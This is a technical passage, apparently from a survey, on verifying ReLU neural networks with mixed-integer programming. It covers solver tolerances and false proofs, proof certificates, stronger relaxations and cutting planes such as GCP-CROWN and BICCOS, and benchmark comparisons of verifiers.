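Dutta and colleagues found that solving this as a single mixed-integer program can take a lot of computation in practice, so their tool, Sherlock, alternates between local search and the solver. To minimise y, Sherlock runs a local search until it stops at some value v, then uses the solver to look for an input with y ≤ v − δ, where δ is the tolerance. If the solver finds one, the local search resumes from there. If it proves that none exists, the minimum lies between v − δ and v.

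The network is linear within any region of inputs where the same neurons stay on, so the local search uses a linear program to find the best input in the current region. It then continues from that input.

The example network with y = 2 − c and δ = 0.1 shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the local search starts at (0, 0), where y = 2. The neuron c is off there, as it is in 15/16 of the box, so small changes to the input have no effect and the search is stuck. The solver then looks for an input with y ≤ 1.9 and finds, say, (2, 1.2), where y = 1.8. In this region y = 5 − s, so the local search goes straight to (2, 2), where y = 1. The solver then proves that no input has y ≤ 0.9, so the minimum is between 0.9 and 1.

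Each new solution from the solver improves the value by at least δ, so the procedure must end. The number of rounds depends on the local search. Sherlock used δ = 0.001 and needed only a few rounds on many of the random networks that Dutta and colleagues tested. For networks with ten inputs and five layers of ten neurons, the average was 22 rounds and the maximum 407. Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex but not with a single minimisation, so their results do not show whether Sherlock is faster than minimising once.

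If only the sign of the minimum matters, the threshold can be zero from the start, and a single feasibility problem decides the property. The local search alone may be enough to disprove a false property. Dutta and colleagues used it to find changes to a few pixels that made the network classify a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2, stopping as soon as the label changed.

Stopping at the first counterexample can also give the wrong answer when the aim is to find the nearest one. The objective is then the distance r, and the first counterexample may be far from the nearest. In the example with y = 2 − c and a maximum radius of 3 around (0, 0), the solver might first find (3, 2.4), where y = −0.4, at distance 3, although y already reaches zero at distance 2.5. The solver can still stop early if the best bound is high enough. Once the best bound on r reaches 2.2, for example, the property holds for every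 radius below 2.2.

The case for finding the worst counterexample is less clear when the aim is to repair a network. In counterexample-guided repair, a verifier finds a counterexample, and a second program changes the network's weights to remove it while keeping performance as good as possible. These steps repeat until the verifier finds no more. Boetius and colleagues proved that this loop may never end if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples.

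Their example is a model with one weight θ and the output θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The repair step chooses the θ closest to zero that removes all the counterexamples found so far. The correct answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, an early-exit verifier may return the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, which approach 1/2 but never reach it. Each repair sets θ to the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 immediately, so one repair is enough.

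Boetius and colleagues also proved that the loop always ends for linear regression models if the verifier returns the worst counterexample, because that counterexample is always at one of the input region's finitely many corners. They could not determine whether worst counterexamples also guarantee that the loop ends for neural networks with a bounded input region.

In their experiments, the theoretical weakness of early exit did not matter. They compared the two modes of ERAN on 50 repair problems for an MNIST network, 34 for the aircraft collision avoidance networks, 100 for a CollisionDetection network and 50 for networks that look up entries in a database. For the aircraft networks, ERAN searched by splitting the input box. On the MNIST and aircraft networks, the optimal mode more often needed fewer repairs, but the early-exit mode was faster in most cases because finding the worst counterexample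 took more time than the avoided repairs saved. On the CollisionDetection and database networks, the total times of the two modes rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

Starting with an attack was even faster on the MNIST network. Boetius and colleagues used a form of PGD to find counterexamples and switched to the early-exit verifier only when the attack found no more. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and some of its counterexamples violated the property by more than the verifier's did.

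## Can the solver's verdict be wrong?

A solver can report a counterexample that does not exist, or report that a false property has been proved. MIP solvers calculate with floating-point numbers, usually with about 16 significant digits, and round the result of every step. They accept small violations of the constraints so that rounding does not make them reject good solutions. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a solution may by default violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and a variable counts as a whole number if it lies within 10⁻⁵ of one. Both limits are absolute, so they do not change with the size of the numbers in the problem.

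### What a large constant does to a small tolerance

Suppose we encode the example network with y = 2 − c, using M = 1,000,000 as the constant for the neuron c. At the input (1, 1), z is −1, so the real network has c = 0 and y = 2. In the program, d₃ should be 0, but the solver also accepts d₃ = 0.00001 as zero, and the inequality c ≤ M·d₃ then allows c to be as large as 10. The other upper limit, c ≤ z + M(1 − d₃), is close to a million, so it doesn't restrict c any further.

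A solver that looks for any solution with y ≤ 0 can therefore report c = 2 and y = 0. One that minimises y can report y = −8, although the real network never gives y below 1.

| Upper constant for c | Largest c with d₃ = 0.00001 | Smallest y at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | −8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 5 (interval arithmetic) | 0.00005 | 1.99995 |
| 1 (LP relaxation) | 0.00001 | 1.99999 |

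In general, this tolerance lets an "off" neuron's value be too high by up to u × 10⁻⁵ and an "on" neuron's value by up to −l × 10⁻⁵. Tight constants keep these errors small but do not remove them. Later layers multiply the errors by their weights and add them up across many neurons.

Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this kind of leak a trickle flow and describes a setting meant to reduce it. Indicator constraints, the if-then rules that Fischetti and Jo used, can also give more accurate solutions, though the solver often takes longer. A third option is to tighten the tolerance. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, it can be set as low as 10⁻⁹, which would limit c to 0.001 even with M = 1,000,000, but very tight values may slow the solver considerably. AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, a page from a maker of modelling software, warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible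 if the tolerance is too small. In the feasibility version, "infeasible" means that the property holds, so tightening the tolerance to prevent false counterexamples could produce a false proof.

### False counterexamples and false proofs

Running the network once on a counterexample shows whether it is false. The callback therefore re-checks each candidate, and the false counterexamples on CollisionDetection did not mislead anyone because they could be detected this way.

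The check must cover whether the input is inside the box, as well as the output. If the example is changed to y = 1.0000005 − c, the property holds by a margin of 0.0000005. But the solver tolerates the input (2.000001, 2), which is outside the box by 10⁻⁶, and the real network gives y = −0.0000005 there. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition allowed a similar fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise tools that proved the property.

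A false proof comes with no input to run. It can arise in several ways, even if the verifier's code has no bugs:

- A neuron bound can be slightly too tight. Let y = 0.9999995 − c, which is negative at (2, 2), where c = 1. If rounding turns the upper limit on z from 1 into 0.999999, the program keeps c at or below 0.999999. The smallest y is then 0.0000005, and the solver "proves" the property.
- The best bound can be too high. Gurobi accepts a linear program's solution as optimal even if moving a variable would still improve the objective, as long as the gain is at most 10⁻⁶ per unit. If that variable could move by 1,000 units, the reported minimum may be up to 0.001 above the true one.
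- The solver can wrongly find no solution at all. Gurobi's page on tolerances takes a linear program with 2,172 variables and changes the units of the variables at random, which has no effect on the optimum in exact arithmetic. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still found the optimum, though it warned of large violations. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi does not consider this a bug.

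The last example is extreme, and a verifier with tight neuron bounds should never produce such a program. But even in a well-scaled program, the solver's verdict can be wrong if the property's margin is near zero.

### The network that runs on the machine

A correct proof about the encoded network might not hold for the deployed one, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds after each operation, often to 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

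By a standard estimate, if a neuron adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 pixels and absolute values that sum to 10, this limit is about 0.0005. Real errors are usually much smaller because positive and negative errors partly cancel, but a proven margin of 0.0001 does not guarantee that the deployed network behaves the same way.

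The solver's verdict can be wrong in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a pretrained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Researchers have also designed networks that mislead complete verifiers.

One could instead verify the program that the machine executes, rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. Without a model of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC, the most cautious of the stronger tools, decided 162 tasks correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC decided 371 correctly and raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo returned between 10 and 27 false proofs, depending on how it modelled the library functions. Modelling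 the rounding does not by itself make a tool reliable, and at present it leaves most tasks undecided.

### Tests with known answers

The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools had no penalties on the 186 aircraft collision avoidance properties. The other three gave 1, 3 and 46 wrong answers, counting false proofs and invalid counterexamples together. The 46 came from Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation.

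This cross-check fails when no tool can find a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set about vision transformers as proved, and none of the other participants could refute any of them. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, according to Zhou and colleagues' paper on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with 206 planted counterexamples.

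They ran four verifiers on it, with a limit of 100 seconds per property and two versions of Marabou. For each network, they mixed the properties that had planted counterexamples with an equal number that had none, so that developers could not simply assume that every property was false. Three of the verifiers returned false proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
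| α,β-CROWN | average-pooling | up to 10 of 20 | wrong assumption in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | average-pooling | up to 10 of 20 | the same |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh and vision transformer | 29 of 38 | unknown |

Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou returned any, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

The shared library, auto_LiRPA, computes bounds by propagation. Its code was written for neighbouring pooling windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without warning when they did either. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect that their error came from an interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver. The only error with a known cause was therefore a programming mistake, and changing the solver's tolerances would not have prevented it.

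On the plain ReLU networks, with convolutional or fully connected layers, no verifier returned a false proof for any of the 137 planted counterexamples. This is only limited evidence that the verifiers are sound, because they often failed to finish. For the networks with one convolutional layer, no verifier proved more than 47.5% of even the properties without planted counterexamples.

A version of SoundnessBench also appeared in the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every property in the benchmark is false, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, reports another finding about the auto_LiRPA library, which "verified" some properties for which a mixed-integer program and several other methods had found counterexamples.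 The paper attributes this to the implementation, since the underlying method is sound.

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, looked for errors caused by rounding. They took nine properties from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers, and switched off the attacks that verifiers normally run first. With a five-minute limit, α,β-CROWN returned false proofs for two of the nine properties on a CPU and for one on a GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT returned two false proofs. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on the whole benchmark, but it used attacks and a MIP solver there.

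Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because they did not trace the individual errors, and PyRAT's soundly rounded CPU version timed out on both properties that the GPU version got wrong. Their separate evidence against Gurobi is weaker still, because it comes from a trigonometric problem with no neural network, and Gurobi's solution differed from a guaranteed one by about 10⁻¹⁴, far less than Gurobi's tolerances allow.

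### Safety margins and outward rounding

A safety margin is the protection that adds the least computation. The verifier stops when the best bound is above some δ, such as 0.001, instead of above zero. This covers any combination of solver error and rounding in the deployed network that stays below δ. Properties with a wide margin take little or no extra time, but those with a margin below δ remain undecided, which could be a substantial loss on a benchmark like CollisionDetection. The choice of δ is also only a rule of thumb unless the user derives it from a proven limit on the errors.

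With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound on a neuron's value down and every upper bound up. For example, a machine that kept only two decimals would enclose 1/3 between 0.33 and 0.34. The resulting interval is slightly wider than it would be with exact arithmetic, but it always contains the exact value.

GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier for GPUs, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. It replaces each coefficient of its linear functions with an interval and widens every sum enough to allow for any order of addition. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also means GPUPoly can't use the standard, highly optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic.

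Careful rounding can take much longer on a CPU that has to keep switching its rounding mode. Tsao and Talbot blame this switching for PyRAT's CPU version solving only one of their nine properties. If a verifier passes its carefully rounded bounds to an ordinary MIP solver, the solver's tolerances apply again.

### Exact solving and proof certificates

An exact solver removes the tolerances. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode of the open-source solver SCIP for mixed-integer programs whose numbers are all fractions. A network's weights meet this condition, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. The solver combines floating-point and exact arithmetic without letting rounding errors affect the result. The verifier must also compute the neuron bounds exactly or round them outwards, so that they are valid. Exact arithmetic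 is slower, because the fractions can grow very long during a calculation.

SCIP can also write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. For a linear program without a solution, the certificate is a list of multipliers. In the example network with y = 2 − c and the LP bounds, the claim that no input gives y ≤ 0 rests on five constraints:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
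|---|---|
| 2 − c ≤ 0 | 1 |
| c − z/4 − 3/4 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| z − a − b + 3 = 0 | 1/4 |
| a − s/2 − 2 ≤ 0 | 1/4 |
| b + s/2 − 2 ≤ 0 | 1/4 |

The checker multiplies each constraint by its number and adds the results. All the variables cancel, leaving 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so the five constraints cannot all hold. If the solver has to branch, it supplies one such list of numbers for each case at the end of the tree, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

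The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore proposes leaving the solver untrusted and checking its certificates, including those for the neuron bounds, with exact fractions. Checking one list of multipliers is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

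A whole proof may contain a huge number of such lists, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs as often extremely large. The paper's best method removes facts that a proof does not need. It cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The same group's verifier, PICID, produces proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. *PICID* (2025) reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases, so some verdicts lack a valid proof.

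The checker itself has to be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025), so rounding could affect it too. But a checker is small enough to be formally proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers such a proof close to infeasible for a mature verifier, but mentions a first certified checker for neural network verification.

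A certificate of this kind covers only the constraints given to the checker. If the software that writes those constraints mishandles average pooling, as auto_LiRPA did, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network. The constraints also describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the user still needs a margin large enough to cover rounding in the deployed network.

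## What do bounds on single neurons leave out?

Even with exact bounds on every neuron, the LP relaxation can allow outputs far from any the network can produce. The triangle is the tightest convex description of one ReLU as a function of its own pre-activation z. But z is usually a weighted sum of many values, and the triangle doesn't account for those individual values or for what other neurons do at the same input. Constraints that use this information can give a tighter bound on y without changing l or u.

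### One neuron with two inputs

Take a neuron with the pre-activation z = v₁ + v₂ − 1.5, where v₁ and v₂ each lie between 0 and 1. This is an example from Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. Here l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the top edge of the triangle is

x ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/4

At the input (1, 0), z is −0.5 and the neuron is off, but the triangle allows x = 0.25. The following constraint, which the big-M encoding lacks, removes this error:

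x ≤ v₂ − d/2

The constraint x ≤ v₂ − d/2 is valid in both cases. If d = 0, then x = 0, which is at most v₂. If d = 1, then x = v₁ + v₂ − 1.5, which is at most v₂ − 0.5 because v₁ is at most 1. At (v₁, v₂) = (1, 0), the constraint becomes x ≤ −d/2, so x and d must both be 0.

Adding this constraint to the big-M constraint x ≤ d/2 eliminates d and gives x ≤ v₂/2. By symmetry, x ≤ v₁/2 also holds. Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, these two inequalities describe the convex hull of the neuron's graph over both inputs, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

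The hull still allows x = 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), although the neuron is off there too. That point is the average of (0, 0), where x = 0, and (1, 1), where x = 0.5, and a convex region must contain the average of any two of its points. The input (1, 0) is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of other inputs in the box, and the hull is exact there. The triangle gives the same bounds on x at both inputs because they have the same z.

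This error grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 100 inputs, each of which can range from −1 to 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1. Then z = 0 and the neuron outputs 0, which is the only output the hull allows, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 50.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* how much verifiers could gain from a better choice of lines or a better dual solution. They put all the LP-based relaxations they knew of in one framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to solve its best relaxation exactly for ReLU networks. The results suggested "an inherent barrier to tight verification" for all these methods.

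For ReLU networks, the barrier is the linear program that relaxes each unstable neuron to a triangle. Bound propagation cannot give a tighter bound than this program with the same l and u. The gap between the program's bound and the true minimum depends on the network, so Salman and colleagues had to measure it.

The barrier does not limit branch and bound, because each split changes the relaxation, or relaxations that use a neuron's individual inputs or consider several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) considers one neuron at a time but uses its individual inputs, as in the example above. Its fast propagation algorithm outperformed the strongest method subject to the barrier on a set of standard test networks.

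### Exponentially many constraints, added when needed

Anderson and colleagues found the hull for a ReLU with any number of inputs. Let the neuron have the weights wᵢ and the bias β, and let each input vᵢ lie between pᵢ and qᵢ. For a negative weight, swap pᵢ and qᵢ. Every subset I of the inputs then gives one constraint:

x ≤ Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ(1 − d)) [for i in I] + Σ wᵢqᵢd [for i not in I] + βd

This is the big-M constraint x ≤ u·d when I is empty, and the big-M constraint x ≤ z − l(1 − d) when I contains all the inputs. The other subsets give the constraints that big-M lacks. If a neuron has n inputs and no zero weights, there are 2ⁿ subsets of its inputs, and Anderson and colleagues proved that none of the resulting constraints is redundant.

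No solver could list all of these constraints for a neuron with 100 inputs, but it only needs to find the most violated one. Suppose the LP relaxation has returned values for x, d and the inputs vᵢ. The most violated constraint is the one with the smallest right-hand side, and each input contributes to that side independently. The verifier therefore compares wᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ(1 − d)) with wᵢqᵢd for each input and puts i in I if the first is smaller. This takes one pass over the inputs.

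In the two-input example, suppose the relaxation returns the input (1, 0) with x = 0.25 and d = 0.5. For v₁ the two terms are 1 and 0.5, so v₁ is left out of I. For v₂ they are 0 and 0.5, so v₂ is included. This gives the earlier constraint x ≤ v₂ − d/2. Its right-hand side is −0.25 at this point, so x = 0.25 violates it.

A cutting plane, or cut, is a constraint that removes fractional solutions of the relaxation but no whole-number solution. The verifier starts with the big-M encoding, solves the relaxation, adds cuts that the solution violates, and solves it again.

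An older formulation is just as strong without exponentially many constraints. It splits each input into two variables, one for when the neuron is off and one for when it is on. But each neuron then needs its own copy of all its inputs, so a fully connected layer of 100 neurons that follows another of 100 needs 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100.

Anderson and colleagues compared these options on two MNIST networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 30 minutes. On the smaller network, the new cuts reduced Gurobi's average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds, even though Gurobi's own cuts were switched off. With its own cuts and the plain big-M encoding, Gurobi ran out of time on 79 of the 100 images. The formulation with copies took 890 seconds on average and ran out of time on 19.

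For the larger network, which has about 3,600 ReLUs, they measured only the bound at the root node. The table reverses their signs so that a positive bound would prove the property. "Improvement" is the average proportion by which each method reduced the bound's distance from zero.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | −302.03 | 3.08 s | – |
| Big-M, new cuts | −254.95 | 8.13 s | 15.44% |
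| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts | −246.87 | 612.65 s | 18.08% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts, 15-second limit | −290.21 | 15 s | 3.75% |
| Copies of the inputs | none | 1,800 s | – |

The new cuts gave most of the improvement that Gurobi's own cuts gave, in about a seventy-fifth of the time. Gurobi also stopped adding new cuts after a few rounds, so 15.44% is not the most they could achieve. All the average bounds are still far below zero, so a verifier would have to branch a great deal to prove robustness. Neither network had been trained to be easy to verify.

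*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends the method to functions with jumps and more than two linear pieces. These include the activations of quantised networks, which store each value in a few bits. Finding a violated cut takes slightly longer for these functions because the algorithm has to sort the inputs.

### Groups of inputs

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise between big-M and the hull. The method divides a neuron's inputs into groups, introduces a variable for each group's weighted sum, and describes the hull over these sums. The relaxation is the same as big-M's with one group and becomes the full hull with one group per input. An intermediate number of groups needs fewer extra variables than the full hull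 and can be tighter than big-M.

The choice of groups matters as well as their number. Suppose a neuron adds four values between −1 and 1. At the input (1, −1, 1, −1) its output is 0, but big-M allows 2. Grouping the first value with the second and the third with the fourth doesn't help, because both sums are 0, the middle of their range from −2 to 2. Grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives sums of 2 and −2. These are the ends of the range, so the relaxation is exact. At the input (1, 1, −1, −1), only the first grouping is exact.

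Each group's sum also needs bounds, and linear programs can give narrower ones than interval arithmetic. In the example network, a and b can each reach 4, but their sum cannot exceed 4, so a group that contains both has a range of 4 instead of 8. Tsay and colleagues point out that bound tightening captures such dependencies within a group. In their experiments, formulations with a few groups outperformed the existing ones.

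### Several neurons at once

The hull of a single neuron does not include the relationship between two neurons. For example, the neurons a = max(s, 0) and b = max(−s, 0) always satisfy a − b = s, but their separate relaxations allow a = 2 and b = 0 at the input (0, 0), where s = 0. If a shortcut connection carries s to the output and y = 1 + s − a + b, then y is 1 for every input, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of −1. Adding the equation a − b = s raises this bound to 1. A relaxation that uses such joint constraints is called a multi-neuron relaxation.

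The maximum of two values between 0 and 1 is another example. A network can compute it with a ReLU as v₂ + max(0, v₁ − v₂), but the triangle allows this to reach 1.5. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound the maximum of any number of such values exactly, if the network computes it in a suitable way.

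The same paper proves that no multi-neuron relaxation is complete for all networks. For example, suppose the second layer of the example network is replaced with e = max(a − b, 0), and let y = 1 − a + e. Since a − b = s, e always equals a, so y is always 1. At s = 4 the first layer gives a = 4 and b = 0, and at s = −4 it gives a = 0 and b = 4. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must also allow the average of these two points, s = 0 with a = b = 2, which gives e = 0 and y = −1. Even the tightest joint convex relaxation of the first layer therefore cannot prove the property, while splitting on the sign of s proves it immediately.

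A typical network has far too many groups of neurons to consider them all. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore use only two or three neurons from one layer at a time. They choose these neurons with a score adapted from branching rules, which estimate where a split would most improve the bounds. Two neurons give eight joint constraints. For each constraint, the method computes a valid constant for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest.

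They added this to Marabou as a first step before the search and tested it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 301 queries with the partial relaxation and 202 with DeepPoly bounds alone. A version that formed groups throughout the network solved only 94, because computing the constraints took too long. But that version did best on one network with multiplication and softmax units, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial version solved 29.

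The gain over DeepPoly came mostly from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the joint constraints, because Shmuel and Katz solve linear programs after adding them and the DeepPoly version does not solve any.

### Moving a solver's cuts to the GPU

MIP solvers generate cuts that can involve any neurons in any layers, as well as the 0/1 variables. In the last example, the cut a ≤ e links two layers and proves the property without branching. Until 2022, fast bound propagation could not use such general cuts. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that the leading verifiers ran out of time on some problems that MIP solvers solved quickly, sometimes without branching. They attributed this to the cuts and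 built GCP-CROWN to use them in bound propagation.

GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier λ ≥ 0, much as complete clipping does with its linear inequalities. The cut a ≤ e means that a − e is never positive, so adding λ(a − e) to y cannot increase it:

y ≥ 1 − a + e + λ(a − e) = 1 − (1 − λ)a + (1 − λ)e

With λ = 1, the a and e terms cancel, which gives y ≥ 1. Without the cut (λ = 0), the best possible bound is y ≥ −1. In a real network, the verifier propagates the remaining function back to the inputs as usual. Every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient ascent, without an LP solver.

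The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, because Gurobi cannot export its own. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching disabled, while the verifier runs branch and bound on the GPU and collects new cuts as CPLEX finds them. The cuts are valid in every branch because CPLEX derives them for the whole problem. Since the cuts improve over time, the verifier handles the easiest branches first and leaves the hard ones until it has better cuts.

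Zhang and colleagues tested this on oval20, a benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. β-CROWN is the same verifier without cuts.

| Network | Time, β-CROWN | Time, with cuts | Branches, β-CROWN | Branches, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.2 s | 4.1 s | 208,018 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.3 s | 3.0 s | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 3.9 s | 41 | 111 |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties. β-CROWN timed out on three for the base network and two for the wide one. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average on the base network and 72 of its 78 seconds on the wide one. The cuts therefore mainly helped with a few very hard properties. On the harder oval21 benchmark, where at most 27 properties could be true, Zhang and colleagues report 23 proofs in their table and 22 in the text. The best tools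 in the 2021 competition had proved 11.

### Cuts from branches already closed

CPLEX may not return any cuts for a large network before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the branch where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. A counterexample cannot have this combination, so the verifier can add

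d₁ + d₂ − d₃ ≤ 1

This constraint removes real inputs, so it is not a cut in the usual sense. But y is positive at every input it removes, so it never excludes a counterexample. If the property is true, the constraint may exclude the input with the smallest y.

On its own, the constraint doesn't help in the rest of the same search tree, because every other branch differs from the closed one in at least one split and so already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the constraint by dropping the splits that seem to have contributed least and recomputing the bound. If the property still holds without the split on neuron 1, the constraint becomes d₂ − d₃ ≤ 0, so neuron 3 must be on whenever neuron 2 is. The shorter constraint also tightens the relaxation in branches where neuron 1 is off.

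BICCOS also explores several shallow trees with different splits before the main search. A constraint found in one tree is valid in all of them. The main search then goes through the tree level by level, because branches near the root have fewer splits and give shorter constraints.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on two benchmarks with image classifiers of up to 31.6 million parameters. On the first, BICCOS proved 125 properties, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts each proved 119. On the second, BICCOS proved 140, β-CROWN 135 and GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts 134. CPLEX's cuts were better on the much smaller networks of the 2022 oval benchmark, where they led to proofs of 25 out of 30 properties, compared with 22 for BICCOS without them. Using both kinds of cuts gave 26.

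Most of the benefit comes from shortening the constraints in the main search. On one CIFAR-10 network, shortening them raised the share of verified images from 47.5% to 52%, and searching several trees added only half a percentage point. On some other networks, the extra trees slightly reduced the number of proofs.

### When is a stronger relaxation worth the extra time?

A stronger relaxation saves time only if it shrinks the search tree by more than it slows down each node. In Anderson and colleagues' root test, the new cuts made the relaxation take 2.6 times as long. If every node slowed down by the same factor, the tree would have to shrink to less than 38% of its original size to save time. On the smaller network, the cuts reduced the total time by a factor of seven.

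The formulation with copies of the inputs also beat the plain big-M encoding on that network, but Gurobi could not solve even its root relaxation on the larger network. So for wide layers, it makes sense to start with big-M and add only violated cuts, or to use a few groups of inputs.

A stronger relaxation can also help compute the neuron bounds. Sosnin and Tsay point out that using more groups per neuron tightens these bounds but makes each linear program slower to solve. The tighter bounds in turn strengthen the relaxation of the final program, which can greatly reduce its solving time.

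The extra work is wasted on easy properties. Shmuel and Katz found several dozen queries that Marabou solved faster with DeepPoly alone. A verifier can avoid much of this waste by trying ordinary bounds first and strengthening the relaxation only if the best bound stays below zero.

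## How do general solvers compare with specialised verifiers?

A general solver such as Gurobi accepts any mixed-integer program. Both general solvers and specialised verifiers search by branch and bound, but a specialised verifier uses the network's structure to compute bounds and choose splits. Bunel and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020, running every method on a single processor core. The leading verifiers have since moved to GPUs, so the rankings are out of date, but the comparison still helps to explain what today's verifiers do differently.

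### The comparison of 2020

In the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, MIPplanet represented the general solvers. The group's own verifiers used Gurobi only to solve linear programs and controlled the search with their own code. Among these, BaBSB splits the input box and BaBSR splits ReLUs. The comparison also included ERAN in its complete mode.

| Networks | ReLUs | Properties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
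| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 188 | BaBSB solved 98.4% with a one-hour limit, MIPplanet at most 79.3% with two hours |
| Reduced MNIST | 1,226 | 1,200 | BaBSR ahead on easy properties, MIPplanet slightly ahead on the hardest |
| Full MNIST | 4,804 | 1,000 | BaBSR clearly first, ERAN second, MIPplanet third |
| TwinStream (correlated neurons) | 5 to 25 per layer | 81 | MIPplanet first |

The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which suits a verifier that splits the input box. BaBSB tries halving the box along each input in turn, computes a quick lower bound on y for both halves, and keeps the lower of the two. It splits on the input with the highest resulting bound, then recomputes all neuron bounds with linear programs. On a sample of 20 properties, BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per node and MIPplanet took 0.017, but BaBSB needed far fewer nodes.

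Images have too many inputs for this to work well. Bunel and colleagues first tried the methods on simple MNIST properties, which MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. BaBSB did much worse than MIPplanet, and Planet, Reluplex and two other specialised methods solved none. On these images, a general solver with a good encoding was therefore better than most of the tools designed for networks. Only BaBSR and ERAN did well enough to enter the full test, which had a one-hour limit per property.

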